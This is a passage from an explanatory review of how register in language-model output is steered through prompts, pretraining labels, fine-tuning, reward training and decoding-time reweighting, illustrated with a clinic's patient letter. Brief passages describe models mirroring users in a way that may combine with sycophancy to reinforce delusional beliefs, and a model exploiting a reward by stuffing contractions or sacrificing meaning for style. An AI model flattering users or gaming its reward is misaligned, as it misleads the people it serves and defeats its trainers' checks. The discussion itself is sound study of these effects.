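The prompt now specifies these features, but it leaves open all the others and how often to use the ones listed. Registers differ mostly in how often features appear, and "use contractions" gives no frequency, so a model could put one in every clause and still follow the instruction. The list also leaves out why Ms Okafor is getting a letter, so the reassurance may be missing.

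The last option is to supply exemplars, sample texts in the register wanted:

> Here are two letters our nurses wrote to other patients. [Letters follow.] Write to Ms Okafor in the same register about her clotted sample from 3 March.

Examples show how often linguistic features occur in a register, which is hard to describe, but they don't show which of their own properties matter. Two example letters might both be short because the news was simple, or both end with "Take care" because the same nurse wrote them, and the model may copy either feature. It may also copy content, such as an instruction to fast, into a letter where it doesn't belong.

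In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how much examples help, though with personal style rather than register. They gave six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, a summary of a text and five samples of its author's writing, then asked for a new text in that author's style. For GPT-4o's emails, a classifier trained on 150 email writers had the intended author among its top five guesses 60 percent of the time when the model was given samples and 29 percent when it wasn't. For genuine emails, the figure was 80 percent.

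Blogs were much harder to imitate. A second classifier, which judged whether two texts had the same author, matched GPT-4o's imitations to the real blogger only 19 percent of the time, up from 8 percent without samples. Going from two samples to ten made little difference. Samples on the same topic as the new text did worse than random ones, perhaps because they showed less of the author's range. A clinic choosing exemplars might therefore do better with letters on several subjects than with five about clotted blood samples. However, this experiment always used emails as models for emails, so the register never had to change. Nieth and colleagues, who did test register, found that exemplars helped only a little.

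The four kinds of prompt combine well because each leaves different things unspecified. A description of the situation can supply the purpose and the reader, a couple of examples can show the usual proportions, and a short list can rule out the model's known bad habits. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) combines description and example for rewriting, using register analysis to describe the example.

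### Inferring a register and continuing one

Nieth and colleagues distinguish implicit from explicit register conditioning. In implicit conditioning, the model has to infer the register from information about the situation. In explicit conditioning, it continues a human text, such as half a letter, that is long enough to display the register. They count exemplars from other situations as implicit conditioning because the model must generalize from them to a new case.

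The terms "explicit control" and "implicit control" can mislead, because *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (2019), a survey of older text generators, uses them in almost the opposite way. It calls control explicit when a user sets the system's parameters and implicit when the system imitates a sample document.

A model given the first half of Ms Okafor's letter can continue the contractions and short sentences without working out that the reader is a worried patient. Doing this well is no evidence that, given only a description of a reader with "no medical training", the model could infer that it should avoid the word "venepuncture". One way to check is to change a single fact, such as making the reader the referring doctor. If the text hardly changes, the model is probably following a template for clinic letters.

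To test whether models can infer the register from the situation, Nieth and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each human text, based on how that text was produced. For stories, the prompt told the model it was a member of an online writing forum and gave it another member's story idea. For conversations, the prompts used records of the speakers, topics and setting. None of the seven open models, which included Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B, matched human writing in any of five registers. Conversation was especially hard, and every model's conversations were less involved (in Biber's sense) than real ones.

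Better phrasing didn't solve the problem. Varying the order, tone and formality of the conversation prompts changed the size of the gap but not the ranking of the models. Small models were more sensitive to the phrasing. All of this work used fairly plain prompts and models that newer ones have overtaken, so it doesn't show how well the best current models infer a register.

### When nobody states a target

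Many requests don't specify a register, so the model has little to go on except the user's wording. A person would probably answer "do i need to fast b4 a blood test" differently from "Please advise whether fasting is required prior to phlebotomy", even though the two questions mean the same thing.

Models adapt in this way too, sometimes more than people do. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real ChatGPT conversations from the days of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with this measure:

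convergence = P(reply has the feature | message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

If 50 percent of all replies contained a negative word such as "not", but 71 percent of replies to messages with a negative word did, the score would be 0.21. A score of 0 means the other party's wording makes no difference.

| Feature | ChatGPT towards users | Users towards ChatGPT | People in everyday English dialogues |
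|---|---|---|---|
| Function words (pronouns, articles and so on) | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Negatives | 0.213 | 0.081 | About 0 |
| Common nouns | 0.442 | 0.141 | 0.132 |

ChatGPT also converged more than its users in the other seven languages tested. The noun figure may partly reflect the shared topic, since a reply to a question about a blood sample can hardly avoid the word "sample". Function words depend less on topic, and ChatGPT's score for them was still about twice that of its users.

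*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) examined 707 English dialogues in which models had replaced one speaker's turns. A parser broke each turn into grammatical rules, such as "a noun phrase can consist of an article and a noun", and the study counted how many rules from the human's last turn reappeared in the reply. All eight instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models reused more rules than the person they replaced. Tuning raised the share of reused rules in every pair of base and tuned models, such as from 16 to 21 percent in Llama 3.1 70B.

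That is only partly mirroring, because the tuned models' replies also overlapped more with sentences from unrelated conversations. Their replies contained more grammatical structure, which gave them more chances to match any sentence. After Eberstadt held the amount of structure constant, the tuned models had 40 percent lower odds of reusing a grammar rule than the base models did. Five of the eight models still reused rules more than people did, four of them by a smaller margin than before. The other three, all Gemma models, no longer differed detectably from people. So the replies do resemble the user's grammar more than a person's would, but much of the resemblance comes from how much the models write. The dialogues came from websites for English learners, and the models could write only 40 tokens per turn, so longer chats may differ.

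The cause of the resemblance matters for fixing it, even if it may not matter to a reader. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that open models often converge more than people do, and in quite different patterns across types of function word. It concludes that the mechanism probably differs from the one behind human accommodation. There is therefore little reason to expect a model to share a person's sense of when to stop converging.

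In the simplest case, mirroring the user's register fails because someone else will read the text. A receptionist might type "tell ms okafor her bloods clotted lol, needs to come back in" to a chatbot, but the letter it writes has to suit Ms Okafor.

Matching the user's tone can also go wrong when the person who writes the message is the one who will read the reply. Suppose Ms Okafor tells the clinic's chatbot, "THIRD time you people have messed up my blood. Unbelievable." Capitals and sarcasm would start a fight, and the default register would sound dismissive. A good receptionist would be as direct as she is, apologise and offer a time. If she wrote "cant sleep, is it leukaemia??", short, plain sentences would suit her, but breathless ones would make her more afraid. She and the clinic have different roles, so their language should differ too. A prompt for such a chatbot should describe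 the clinic's role, because "match the user's tone" would be bad advice for the patients who need the most care.

Models can also overshoot the user's register. In August 2026 a TechRadar writer reported that, in a chat about a television series, ChatGPT introduced a stronger swear word when he had written nothing stronger than "God damn". This is an anecdote, and similar reports from other users may reflect a change in the model rather than mirroring. Eberstadt, drawing on work by Augustin and colleagues, raises a more serious worry that linguistic alignment may combine with personalisation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to build up delusional beliefs. Eberstadt measured only grammatical alignment and did not measure harm to users.

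### Tone controls in products

Users who don't want to write prompts can pick a setting. In ChatGPT, the "base style and tone" menu offers Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Users can also set four "characteristics" (warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji) to more, default or less. According to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025), OpenAI added these in December 2025, probably partly in response to complaints that GPT-5 sounded less friendly than GPT-4o. They were still available in October 2026, when Komando's *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (2026) recommended turning all four down for work.

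Each setting can change several features of the text at once. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates the settings with tips for a job interview. The warmer version opens with "You've got this", and the cooler one with "Preparation should include company research". The cooler version drops "you" and replaces verbs with nouns, which also moves the text towards the informational end of Biber's first dimension. A clinic that wanted a calmer letter could therefore get a more bureaucratic one. The base styles do cover at least one choice that English verbs don't show. In languages that mark formality in the verb, Professional is supposed to use workplace forms, which for German should mean *Sie*.

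OpenAI says that a personality, its name for a base style, doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. That claim covers capability, but not whether a warm answer is as accurate as a neutral one. The company also says that a personality affects how ChatGPT talks to the user and doesn't necessarily carry over to an email or post the user asks it to draft. Choosing Friendly will therefore do little for Ms Okafor's letter, and the receptionist still has to describe the register in the request.

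Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* announces that Claude's preset Concise, Explanatory and Formal styles will disappear and that users' custom styles will become skills. A user switches on a skill and then calls it with a typed command, such as "/concise-pirate-style" for a style named "concise pirate". People who don't want skills can describe the tone in instructions that apply to all their conversations.

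Google also relies on written instructions. In May 2026, it let Google Docs users save lasting instructions for Gemini. Its examples included a label, "a concise and professional tone", and a specific feature, answers in bullet points (Google, 2026). In September, Google extended this to Gmail, Drive, Chat, Sheets and Slides (Google, *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps*, 2026). A user can save up to 1,000 instructions. In July, Google was also testing controls for the energy, warmth, formality and speed of Gemini's spoken voice, according to Pal's *Gemini could finally let you choose how friendly it sounds* (2026).

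Many of these presets work by changing the prompt. Anthropic's *Output styles*, the documentation for a similar feature in its coding tool Claude Code, explains that a style modifies the system prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports that ChatGPT's settings probably extend its custom instructions. The presets are labels, so they have the same weaknesses as other labels, and none of them specifies who will read the text or why.

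### Conflicting instructions

A single reply may have to satisfy the operator's system prompt, a base style, saved instructions, memories of earlier chats and the latest request. OpenAI warns that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious answers, can override or weaken a personality, as can instructions given during a chat. Komando advises checking the custom instructions for leftovers such as "be encouraging" before concluding that a setting doesn't work.

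Instructions can also conflict within one prompt, as "be brief" and "explain every medical term" do in a 160-character text message. A prompt that states the priority ("if there isn't room, leave the term out") doesn't leave the model to guess which instruction matters more.

The grammar of the instruction may matter too. *Imperative Interference* (2026) distinguishes commands ("Do X") from statements ("X is the case") in system prompts and finds that the same content has different effects in different languages. It attributes this to how forceful the imperative is in each language. A clinic that translates its English prompt into Polish should retest the translated version.

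### Drift over a conversation

A register set at the start of a conversation can fade even without a conflicting request. In an early measurement, Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026).

In April 2026, Reani, Zhang and Tian ran much longer conversations for *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026). They wrote 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health, and sent the messages to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered every script three times, once with no added system prompt, once with a system prompt asking for a cold, impersonal manner, and once with a system prompt asking for sarcasm. An LLM judge scored all 90,000 replies on seven-point scales.

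The table shows how much the replies differed from the same model's default replies. The difference is measured on empathy and human-likeness for the cold prompt, and on harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness for the sarcastic prompt.

| Model | Cold, early | Cold, late | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | 2.78 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | 2.84 | 1.12 |
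| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | 3.80 | 3.65 |

The cold prompt kept 72 to 85 percent of its early effect. Sarcasm lost more than half its effect in two models and almost none in Gemini, so drift isn't inevitable. The cold manner faded about twice as fast in finance, medicine and mental health as in entertainment. This could be a problem in a clinic, where the situation may call for a neutral manner.

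The prompted replies account for only part of the narrowing. In DeepSeek-V3, the cold replies grew warmer by 0.82 points over 100 turns, but the gap between them and the default replies shrank by 1.15, so the default replies probably became about 0.3 points cooler. The users were scripted and never reacted to the replies. The judge agreed only moderately with people about human-likeness.

Conversations can also pull a model away from its default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models' internal activations moved away from the usual assistant persona in therapy-like chats and in philosophical chats about AI, but only slightly in coding and writing. Activations are different from wording, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that the direction of drift depends on the starting point and the subject.

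The causes of this drift are still uncertain. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several proposals. One is that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows, because the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier text, is spread over more text. Sycophancy may contribute, and so may mirroring, since every user message gives the model another example of the user's register. Blevins found no consistent rise in convergence from turn to turn, but notes that steady convergence can still bring two speakers closer over time.

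Some apparent drift happens because the model is following instructions. In one task in *Drift No More?* (2025), the user first asks for a formal academic tone, later for something "slightly more conversational", and then for a personal anecdote. A model that becomes less formal in that task may be following the latest request. Drift is a clearer failure when the user hasn't asked for a change, as in the scripts of Reani and colleagues.

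For the clinic's letters, the easiest precaution is to start a new chat for each one and include the full description of the situation. A chatbot that has long conversations with patients can't do that, so its operator has to test the register late in a conversation as well as in the first reply.

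## Training a model to follow register labels, examples or rewards

Training changes the model itself, whereas a prompt has to describe the register again in every chat and can have less effect as the chat goes on. A clinic with years of letters, notes and text messages could label each text by type, such as "patient letter", and train a model on them so that it learns what kind of writing follows each label. It could instead train the model only on the nurses' letters, which makes their wording more likely whatever the prompt. Or it could score new letters the model writes and train it to get higher scores, in which case the model learns whatever the scorer rewards.

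### Politeness tags and control codes

An early use of labels comes from machine translation. English text often doesn't show whether a German translation should use the informal *du* or the polite *Sie*. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, let the user decide. They took 5.58 million pairs of English and German film subtitles and used grammar rules to find German sentences that address someone, 1.09 million of them informally and 0.48 million politely. They added a matching tag as an extra word at the end of the English sentence and trained a translation system on the result.

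They tagged only about half of these sentences on each pass through the data, so that the system would still work without a tag. They also put random tags on half of the sentences that address nobody. This taught the system to ignore irrelevant tags, since it might otherwise have inserted pronouns to match them.

On 2,000 test sentences containing "you", the system translated 74 percent informally when it had no tag. With the polite tag, 86 percent came out polite and 3 percent informal. With the informal tag, 92 percent came out informal and 1 percent polite. The rest addressed nobody directly. The system still translated "You foolish boy" with *du* when given the polite tag, presumably because insults and *Sie* rarely occur together in film dialogue.

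Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, extended the idea from one pronoun to whole varieties of text. They trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of writing and put a control code at the start of every passage. Most codes named the source, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or a particular Reddit forum, so nobody had to label texts by hand. The model learned to predict each word from the earlier words and the code:

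P(text | code) = P(word₁ | code) × P(word₂ | word₁, code) × …

The model continued "My neighbor is" with "a jerk" under the code Relationships and with "threatening to sue me" under the code Legal. The code changed the events as well as the wording because relationship forums and legal advice forums differ in both.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) explains that without a label, the model has to infer the source from the text so far, just as it has to infer the register from a prompt. Whoever writes that text can therefore change the model's style, and a few Reddit-like sentences can make it write like Reddit. Similarly, a receptionist who pastes the laboratory's note into a request for a patient letter risks getting a letter that reads like the note. A label lets the user name the source, though the model can still weigh the label against the text, as "You foolish boy" shows. *Steerable by Design*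 sends its labels through a separate channel that the model can read while it writes but that the text can't alter.

A code stands only for the kind of text it labelled in training. *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in generated text, traced CTRL's code Opinion to a single Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, so somebody who chose that code to get a newspaper editorial would get a forum debate instead. CTRL also had only about 50 codes. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) looked for codes to match seven topics and found none for two of them, military matters and space.

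Keskar and colleagues got around the fixed list for part of the data by using each page's web address as its code. The model learned how addresses are built. Given an invented news address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, it wrote about Bush and Blair if the address contained 2007 and about Obama and Cameron if the address contained 2014.

### Labels in recent pretraining

Researchers returned to labels in 2025 for a different purpose, to reduce the amount of training a model needs. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the website's name before each document for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the last 10 percent, so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary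 model trained on 240 billion. Replacing each name with a random string worked just as well, so the benefit came from showing the model which documents belong together.

The meaning of the name did matter for steering. On a test of common-sense questions, the same model scored 60.9 percent when the questions followed the address of a trivia site and 53.6 percent when they followed that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. A label that a user picks for its tone can therefore also change how often the model answers correctly.

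In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) tested labels closer to registers. A classifier gave each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as "Personal Blog" or "Knowledge Article", and the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the labelled pages. The labels didn't speed up training, but they steered the output, especially when the researchers amplified the labels' effect during generation. On health prompts, an amplified "Health, Knowledge Article" label raised GPT-4o's ratings of the text from 8.0 to 9.1 out of 10. The same treatment didn't improve the ratings of a model trained without labels.

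Those ratings covered coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance, so they didn't measure whether the text read like a knowledge article. The examples suggest that topic and register changed together. Asked to complete "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" under the label "Fashion & Beauty, Personal Blog", the model gave a sensible reason and then switched to Roman clothing. With the label at double strength, it wrote that Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup".

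Finer labels may reduce the amount of training data a model needs. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) had a language model write free-form descriptions of each page's topic and format. A model trained with these descriptions needed 80 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, whereas labels from a fixed list of 24 topics and 24 formats didn't reduce the number needed. This fits Biber and Conrad's point that a narrow register is more informative than a broad one.

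Training with labels may also make a model less useful to people who don't use them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that labels improved results with long prompts but not with short ones. Its explanation is that a model that always sees a label gets less practice at inferring the kind of text from a few words. If that holds for real language, a model trained with labels could be worse at guessing the register from the one-line requests most people send to a chatbot.

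At least one large model now uses the method. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports putting the content type (code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source before each training text. The stated aim was efficient learning, and a label as broad as "book" would do little to distinguish a letter from a note.

### The registers in the training text

A label can only produce kinds of writing that the model was trained on, so the mix of registers in the training text matters too. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to sort English web pages into registers such as how-to instructions, narrative, opinion, interactive discussion and speech. They trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each register, using up to 100 billion tokens, and tested all the models on nine standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

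Every model trained on a single register did worse than one trained on the unsorted mix, except the one trained on pages that combined instructions with informational description. The model trained on news was one of the weakest, while the one trained on opinion, which includes reviews and sermons, came fourth. Each register also had its own strengths. How-to pages helped with questions about physical objects but hardly at all with world knowledge, and narrative helped with social situations.

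Training on equal parts how-to pages, descriptions, opinion and the instructional-informational hybrid gave the best results. A model trained on this mix beat one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web collection. Adding discussion forums and transcribed speech lowered the scores.

Myntti and colleagues measured correct answers, not the register the models wrote in. Their results matter for register because developers choose training text by such scores. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) describes work by Wettig and colleagues that adjusted the mix of topics and formats to do well on two of the same tests. A developer who followed Myntti and colleagues' results would cut back on forums and speech, the web registers most like conversation. This might be one reason models write conversation poorly, though nobody has tested that link directly.

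### Fine-tuning on examples

Few organisations can afford to pretrain a model, but many can fine-tune one on a small collection of texts. The usual objective is the same next-word prediction as in pretraining:

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln P(wordₜ | prompt, earlier words)

Suppose a nurse wrote "We couldn't finish", and after "We" the model gives "couldn't" a probability of 0.05. That word adds 3.0 to the sum. Training adjusts the model to make the nurse's word more likely, and at a probability of 0.4 the word would add only 0.9. Over thousands of letters, the model learns how often nurses use contractions, which a written instruction leaves out.

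Adjusting every number in a large model takes a lot of memory. A low-rank adapter leaves the original numbers alone and learns a small correction to them:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is one of the model's grids of numbers, and B and A are two much thinner grids. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the correction is stored as about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. The clinic could keep one adapter for letters and another for notes, and switch between them on the same model.

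The training prompts matter as much as the texts. If the clinic trained on the letters alone, the model would have to learn what to say and how to say it at the same time. The clinic could do better by having another model list the facts in each old letter, then training with those facts as the prompt and the letter as the answer. Because the prompt then supplies most of the content, training teaches the model more about wording.

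Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, used such pairs to imitate individual authors. They were training for style rather than register, but the method is the same. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, including Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro, and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe what happened in each excerpt, and fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o for each author to write the excerpts from the descriptions.

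Twenty-eight writers from leading US creative writing programmes each imitated authors in passages of up to 450 words, for $75 a passage. They worked from 20 samples of the author's prose, a description of the style and an outline of the content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were prompted with the same materials, with no extra training, for a wider set of 50 authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which.

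The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The figures for prompting are converted from the study's odds ratios.

| | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the author's style, expert readers | 29% | 74% |
| Closer to the author's style, general readers | 51% | 80% |
| Better written, expert readers | 27% | 58% |
| Better written, general readers | 57% | 70% |

The study's odds ratios can mislead. When experts judged style, the fine-tuned models won 74 percent of the time, or about three times for every loss. The study reports this as an odds ratio of 8.16, which can be misread as eight wins for every loss.

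Fine-tuning also seems to have removed much of the default manner. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 percent of the passages from prompted models but only 3 percent of those from fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, clichés explained part of expert readers' dislike of detectable passages, but afterwards they explained almost none of it.

Each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage, so the results for any single author are unreliable, although the overall pattern rests on 30 passages. General readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less training to imitate an author's voice. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among experts. In interviews afterwards, many of the writers who learned that they had preferred AI text began to value writing for the process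 and intention behind it.

### How much text, and what else the model learns

Chakrabarty and colleagues found no relation between the size of an author's collection and readers' preferences, but all the collections were large. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, at $25 per million tokens of training text, which implies collections of roughly 0.9 to 11 million tokens. Ms Okafor's letter is about 100 tokens long, so even the smallest collection equals some 9,000 such letters. A clinic with 300 good letters would have far less text than the study tested.

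Minimising the loss teaches the model whatever is predictable in the training text, not just its register. If every old letter gives the same phone number, the model will learn the number and keep using it after it changes. If nearly all the letters concern harmless problems, "it doesn't mean anything is wrong with you" becomes a likely sentence in any letter, including one about a tumour. The model can learn opinions in the same way. Keskar and colleagues used CTRL in reverse to find which sources best predicted a sentence. For "Carbs are your enemy when you want to get lean", these were forums on fitness, weight loss and the keto diet. A model trained to write like those forums would probably also learn their views on carbohydrates. Similarly, training for a warmer tone may make a model less accurate.

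Another risk is that the model copies its training text. Chakrabarty and colleagues found little overlap between their passages and the original books. In *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026), edited low-rank adapters copied much less from the training text than direct fine-tuning did, and scored higher on similarity to the author. Copying would be more serious for a clinic than for someone imitating a novelist, because the clinic's old letters contain patients' names and diagnoses. The clinic should remove those before training.

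### Turning a register score into a reward

Fine-tuning needs good examples. Reward training only needs a way to recognise good writing, such as a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be a patient letter. In one common method, called GRPO, the model writes several drafts for the same prompt, and a program compares each draft's score with the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

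Suppose four letters to Ms Okafor score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The best letter has an advantage of +1.3 and the worst has −1.3, so training makes the best letter's wording more likely and the worst letter's wording less likely. A clinic could also score each letter by how far it is from a chosen level of formality.

The model will learn the easiest way to raise the score. If the score counted contractions, it might learn to write "We've seen it's clotted, so you'd best call and we'll book what's needed." Each added contraction would raise the score even as the letter got worse.

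A score that covers only one goal can fail in either direction, as *AuthorMix* (2026) shows. The system rewrites a text in an author's style, and its reward multiplies a style score by a meaning score:

reward = √(style × meaning)

With this formula, a draft that scores 0.9 on style and 0.1 on meaning earns 0.3, while one that scores 0.5 on both earns 0.5. An ordinary average would give both drafts 0.5, so a model could sacrifice meaning for style without lowering its reward. When the researchers rewarded meaning alone, the model learned to return the original almost unchanged. When they rewarded style alone, it lost some of the meaning and, surprisingly, scored lower on style too, at 0.11 against 0.15 for the combined reward. They tested this on only two authors and 20 pairs of texts, so the last result may not replicate.

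*Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) used a program that scores similarity to a classic author as its reward, and describes what such a program needs. The score has to rise gradually as the imitation improves, because if every early draft scored 0, every score would equal the group average and the model would learn nothing. The program also has to work for texts of different lengths, and it mustn't rely on topic. A scoring program that associated the word "blood" with patient letters would reward a model for mentioning blood.

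### One reward for everybody

Preference training often pools the choices of all raters. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer a friendly version of a message and 40 percent a formal one, and the reward model doesn't know who will read it. The usual formula for turning choices into rewards gives the friendly version a lead of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.4. Training then shifts the model's habits:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

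The setting β controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If the model used to write each version half the time and β is 0.1, it will now write the friendly one 98 percent of the time, even though 40 percent of people wanted the formal one. With the same β, even the 52.4 percent preference that Juzek and Ward found for words like "nuanced" would take a model from using the preferred wording 50 percent of the time to 72 percent. These figures assume that training reaches its exact optimum, which real training doesn't, but they show how a modest majority preference can lead a model to use one register almost all the time.

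One response is to give each person a separate reward. *PersRM-R1* (2025) trains a personalised reward model and generates some of its training data by prompting a language model to imitate the tone, structure and style of a sample text. This could account for differences in patients' tastes, but it wouldn't settle register, because the same patient needs a full letter on paper and two short sentences on her phone. To reward the right register, the reward model also needs the situation as input, and raters have to judge each text as its intended reader would.

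### Cost, range and unfamiliar situations

| | Labels in pretraining | Fine-tuning on examples | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Training a model from scratch | Collecting and cleaning the texts | Building a scorer that is hard to exploit |
| Targets | Every register with a label | Usually one per adapter | Anything a scorer can measure |
| Likely failure in a new situation | No suitable label, or one that brings its topic along | Habits from the old texts | High scores for unsuitable text |

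Training costs vary widely. *SweCTRL-Mini* (2023), a Swedish model based on CTRL, took about 11,900 GPU hours, including experiments, while Chakrabarty and colleagues' study reports a median of $81 per author. For most users, reward training falls in between, since the model has to write several drafts for every prompt and each draft has to be scored. Models trained in these ways often give strong and stable control, but *DLM-SWAI* (2026) notes that each new attribute typically needs new data and another round of training.

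Labels have the best record of working in combinations absent from training. When Keskar and colleagues combined CTRL's diet and translation codes, which had never appeared together in training, the model produced coherent English and German lines about dieting. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trained special tokens that each stand for one property, using models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Training used pairs of properties, but the tokens also worked three at a time. The properties were all ones a program can check, such as length and formatting, and the study didn't test tone or style.

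A clinic could get the benefit of labels without pretraining a model. It could fine-tune one model on notes, letters and text messages together, with each text's situational profile in the prompt. The model could then learn to describe the same clotted sample differently to a doctor and a patient, and it would have some basis for handling a situation between the two, such as a letter to a patient who is a nurse. The collection would need some letters with bad news, because a model trained only on reassuring letters would learn little about how to write for a profile that includes "tumour".

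## Changing the register while the model is generating

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A clinic that runs an open model on its own computers can change the register while the model writes, without changing the weights. It can change the probabilities of the possible next words just before the software picks one, or change the activations, the intermediate numbers from which the model calculates those probabilities. Chat apps don't let users do either, so these methods are mainly for people who run a model themselves.

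### Reweighting the next word

Suppose the clinic wants a formal letter and the model has got as far as "Your treatment will". It might continue with "start", "begin" or "commence". The clinic also has a classifier that estimates, from an unfinished letter, how likely the finished one is to be formal. There are two ways to calculate the chance that the next word is "commence" and the letter turns out formal, and they must agree:

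p(word | text) × p(register | text + word) = p(register | text) × p(word | text, register)

The clinic needs the last term, which is the probability of each word in a formal letter. Dividing both sides by p(register | text) isolates it. That divisor is the same for all three words, so the software can leave it out and rescale the results to add up to 1:

p(word | text, register) ∝ p(word | text) × p(register | text + word)

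The language model supplies p(word | text) and the classifier supplies p(register | text + word). Raising the classifier's estimate to a power controls how much it counts:

p(word | text, register) ∝ p(word | text) × p(register | text + word)^strength

At strength 0, the classifier has no effect. At strength 1, the formula gives the true probabilities for a formal letter if both estimates are accurate. Above 1, it exaggerates the formality. The probabilities in this example are invented.

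| Word | Model's probability | Probability that the letter is formal | Result at strength 1 | Result at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| begin | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| commence | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

At strength 1, "start" gets 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, "begin" gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and "commence" gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. These add up to 0.46, and dividing each by 0.46 gives the probabilities in the table, where "commence" is as likely as "start". At strength 2 the products are 0.054, 0.050 and 0.162, so the probability of "commence" rises to 61 percent. At strength 4 it would be 88 percent, and a letter that used the more formal word every time would read like a parody.

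### Four systems and what is left for them to do

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers built several systems that steer the choice of the next word towards a target, differing mainly in what steers it. *Plug and Play Language Models* used a small classifier and adjusted the model's activations until the classifier's score rose, which took several extra passes through the model for every word. FUDGE, which Yang and Klein published in 2021, follows the formula above most closely. Its classifier learns to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have the desired property.

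DExperts, also from 2021, replaces the classifier with two extra language models, an "expert" trained on text with the wanted property and an "anti-expert" trained on text with the opposite one. It raises a word's probability if the expert gives that word a higher probability than the anti-expert does.

Classifier-free guidance, which came to text from image generation, needs no second model. The software runs the same model with and without an instruction such as "write formally", and multiplies each word's ordinary probability by this factor before rescaling:

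[p(word | text, instruction) ÷ p(word | text)]^strength

If the instruction raises the probability of "commence" from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio is 1.5, and a strength of 3 turns it into a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is proportional to p(instruction | text + word), so the model serves as its own classifier. A higher strength also amplifies the model's misunderstandings, so if "formal" makes "necessitating a repeat collection" more likely, raising the strength makes it more likely still.

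Instruction-tuned models now do most of this work, since anyone can type "write formally". *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues for a simpler kind of reweighting that uses word counts instead of a classifier. The method scores each token by how much more often it occurs in the target kind of text than in other kinds, then divides that score by its standard error so that rare words count for less.

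Suppose "sorry" occurs 40 times in the clinic's patient letters and 5 times in the same amount of notes to doctors, while another word occurs 8 times in the letters and once in the notes. Both words are eight times as frequent in the letters, but "sorry" scores about 4.4 and the rarer word 2.0. At each step, the software takes the model's 100 most likely tokens, picks the 50 with the highest scores, multiplies their probabilities by about 4.5, and then rescales.

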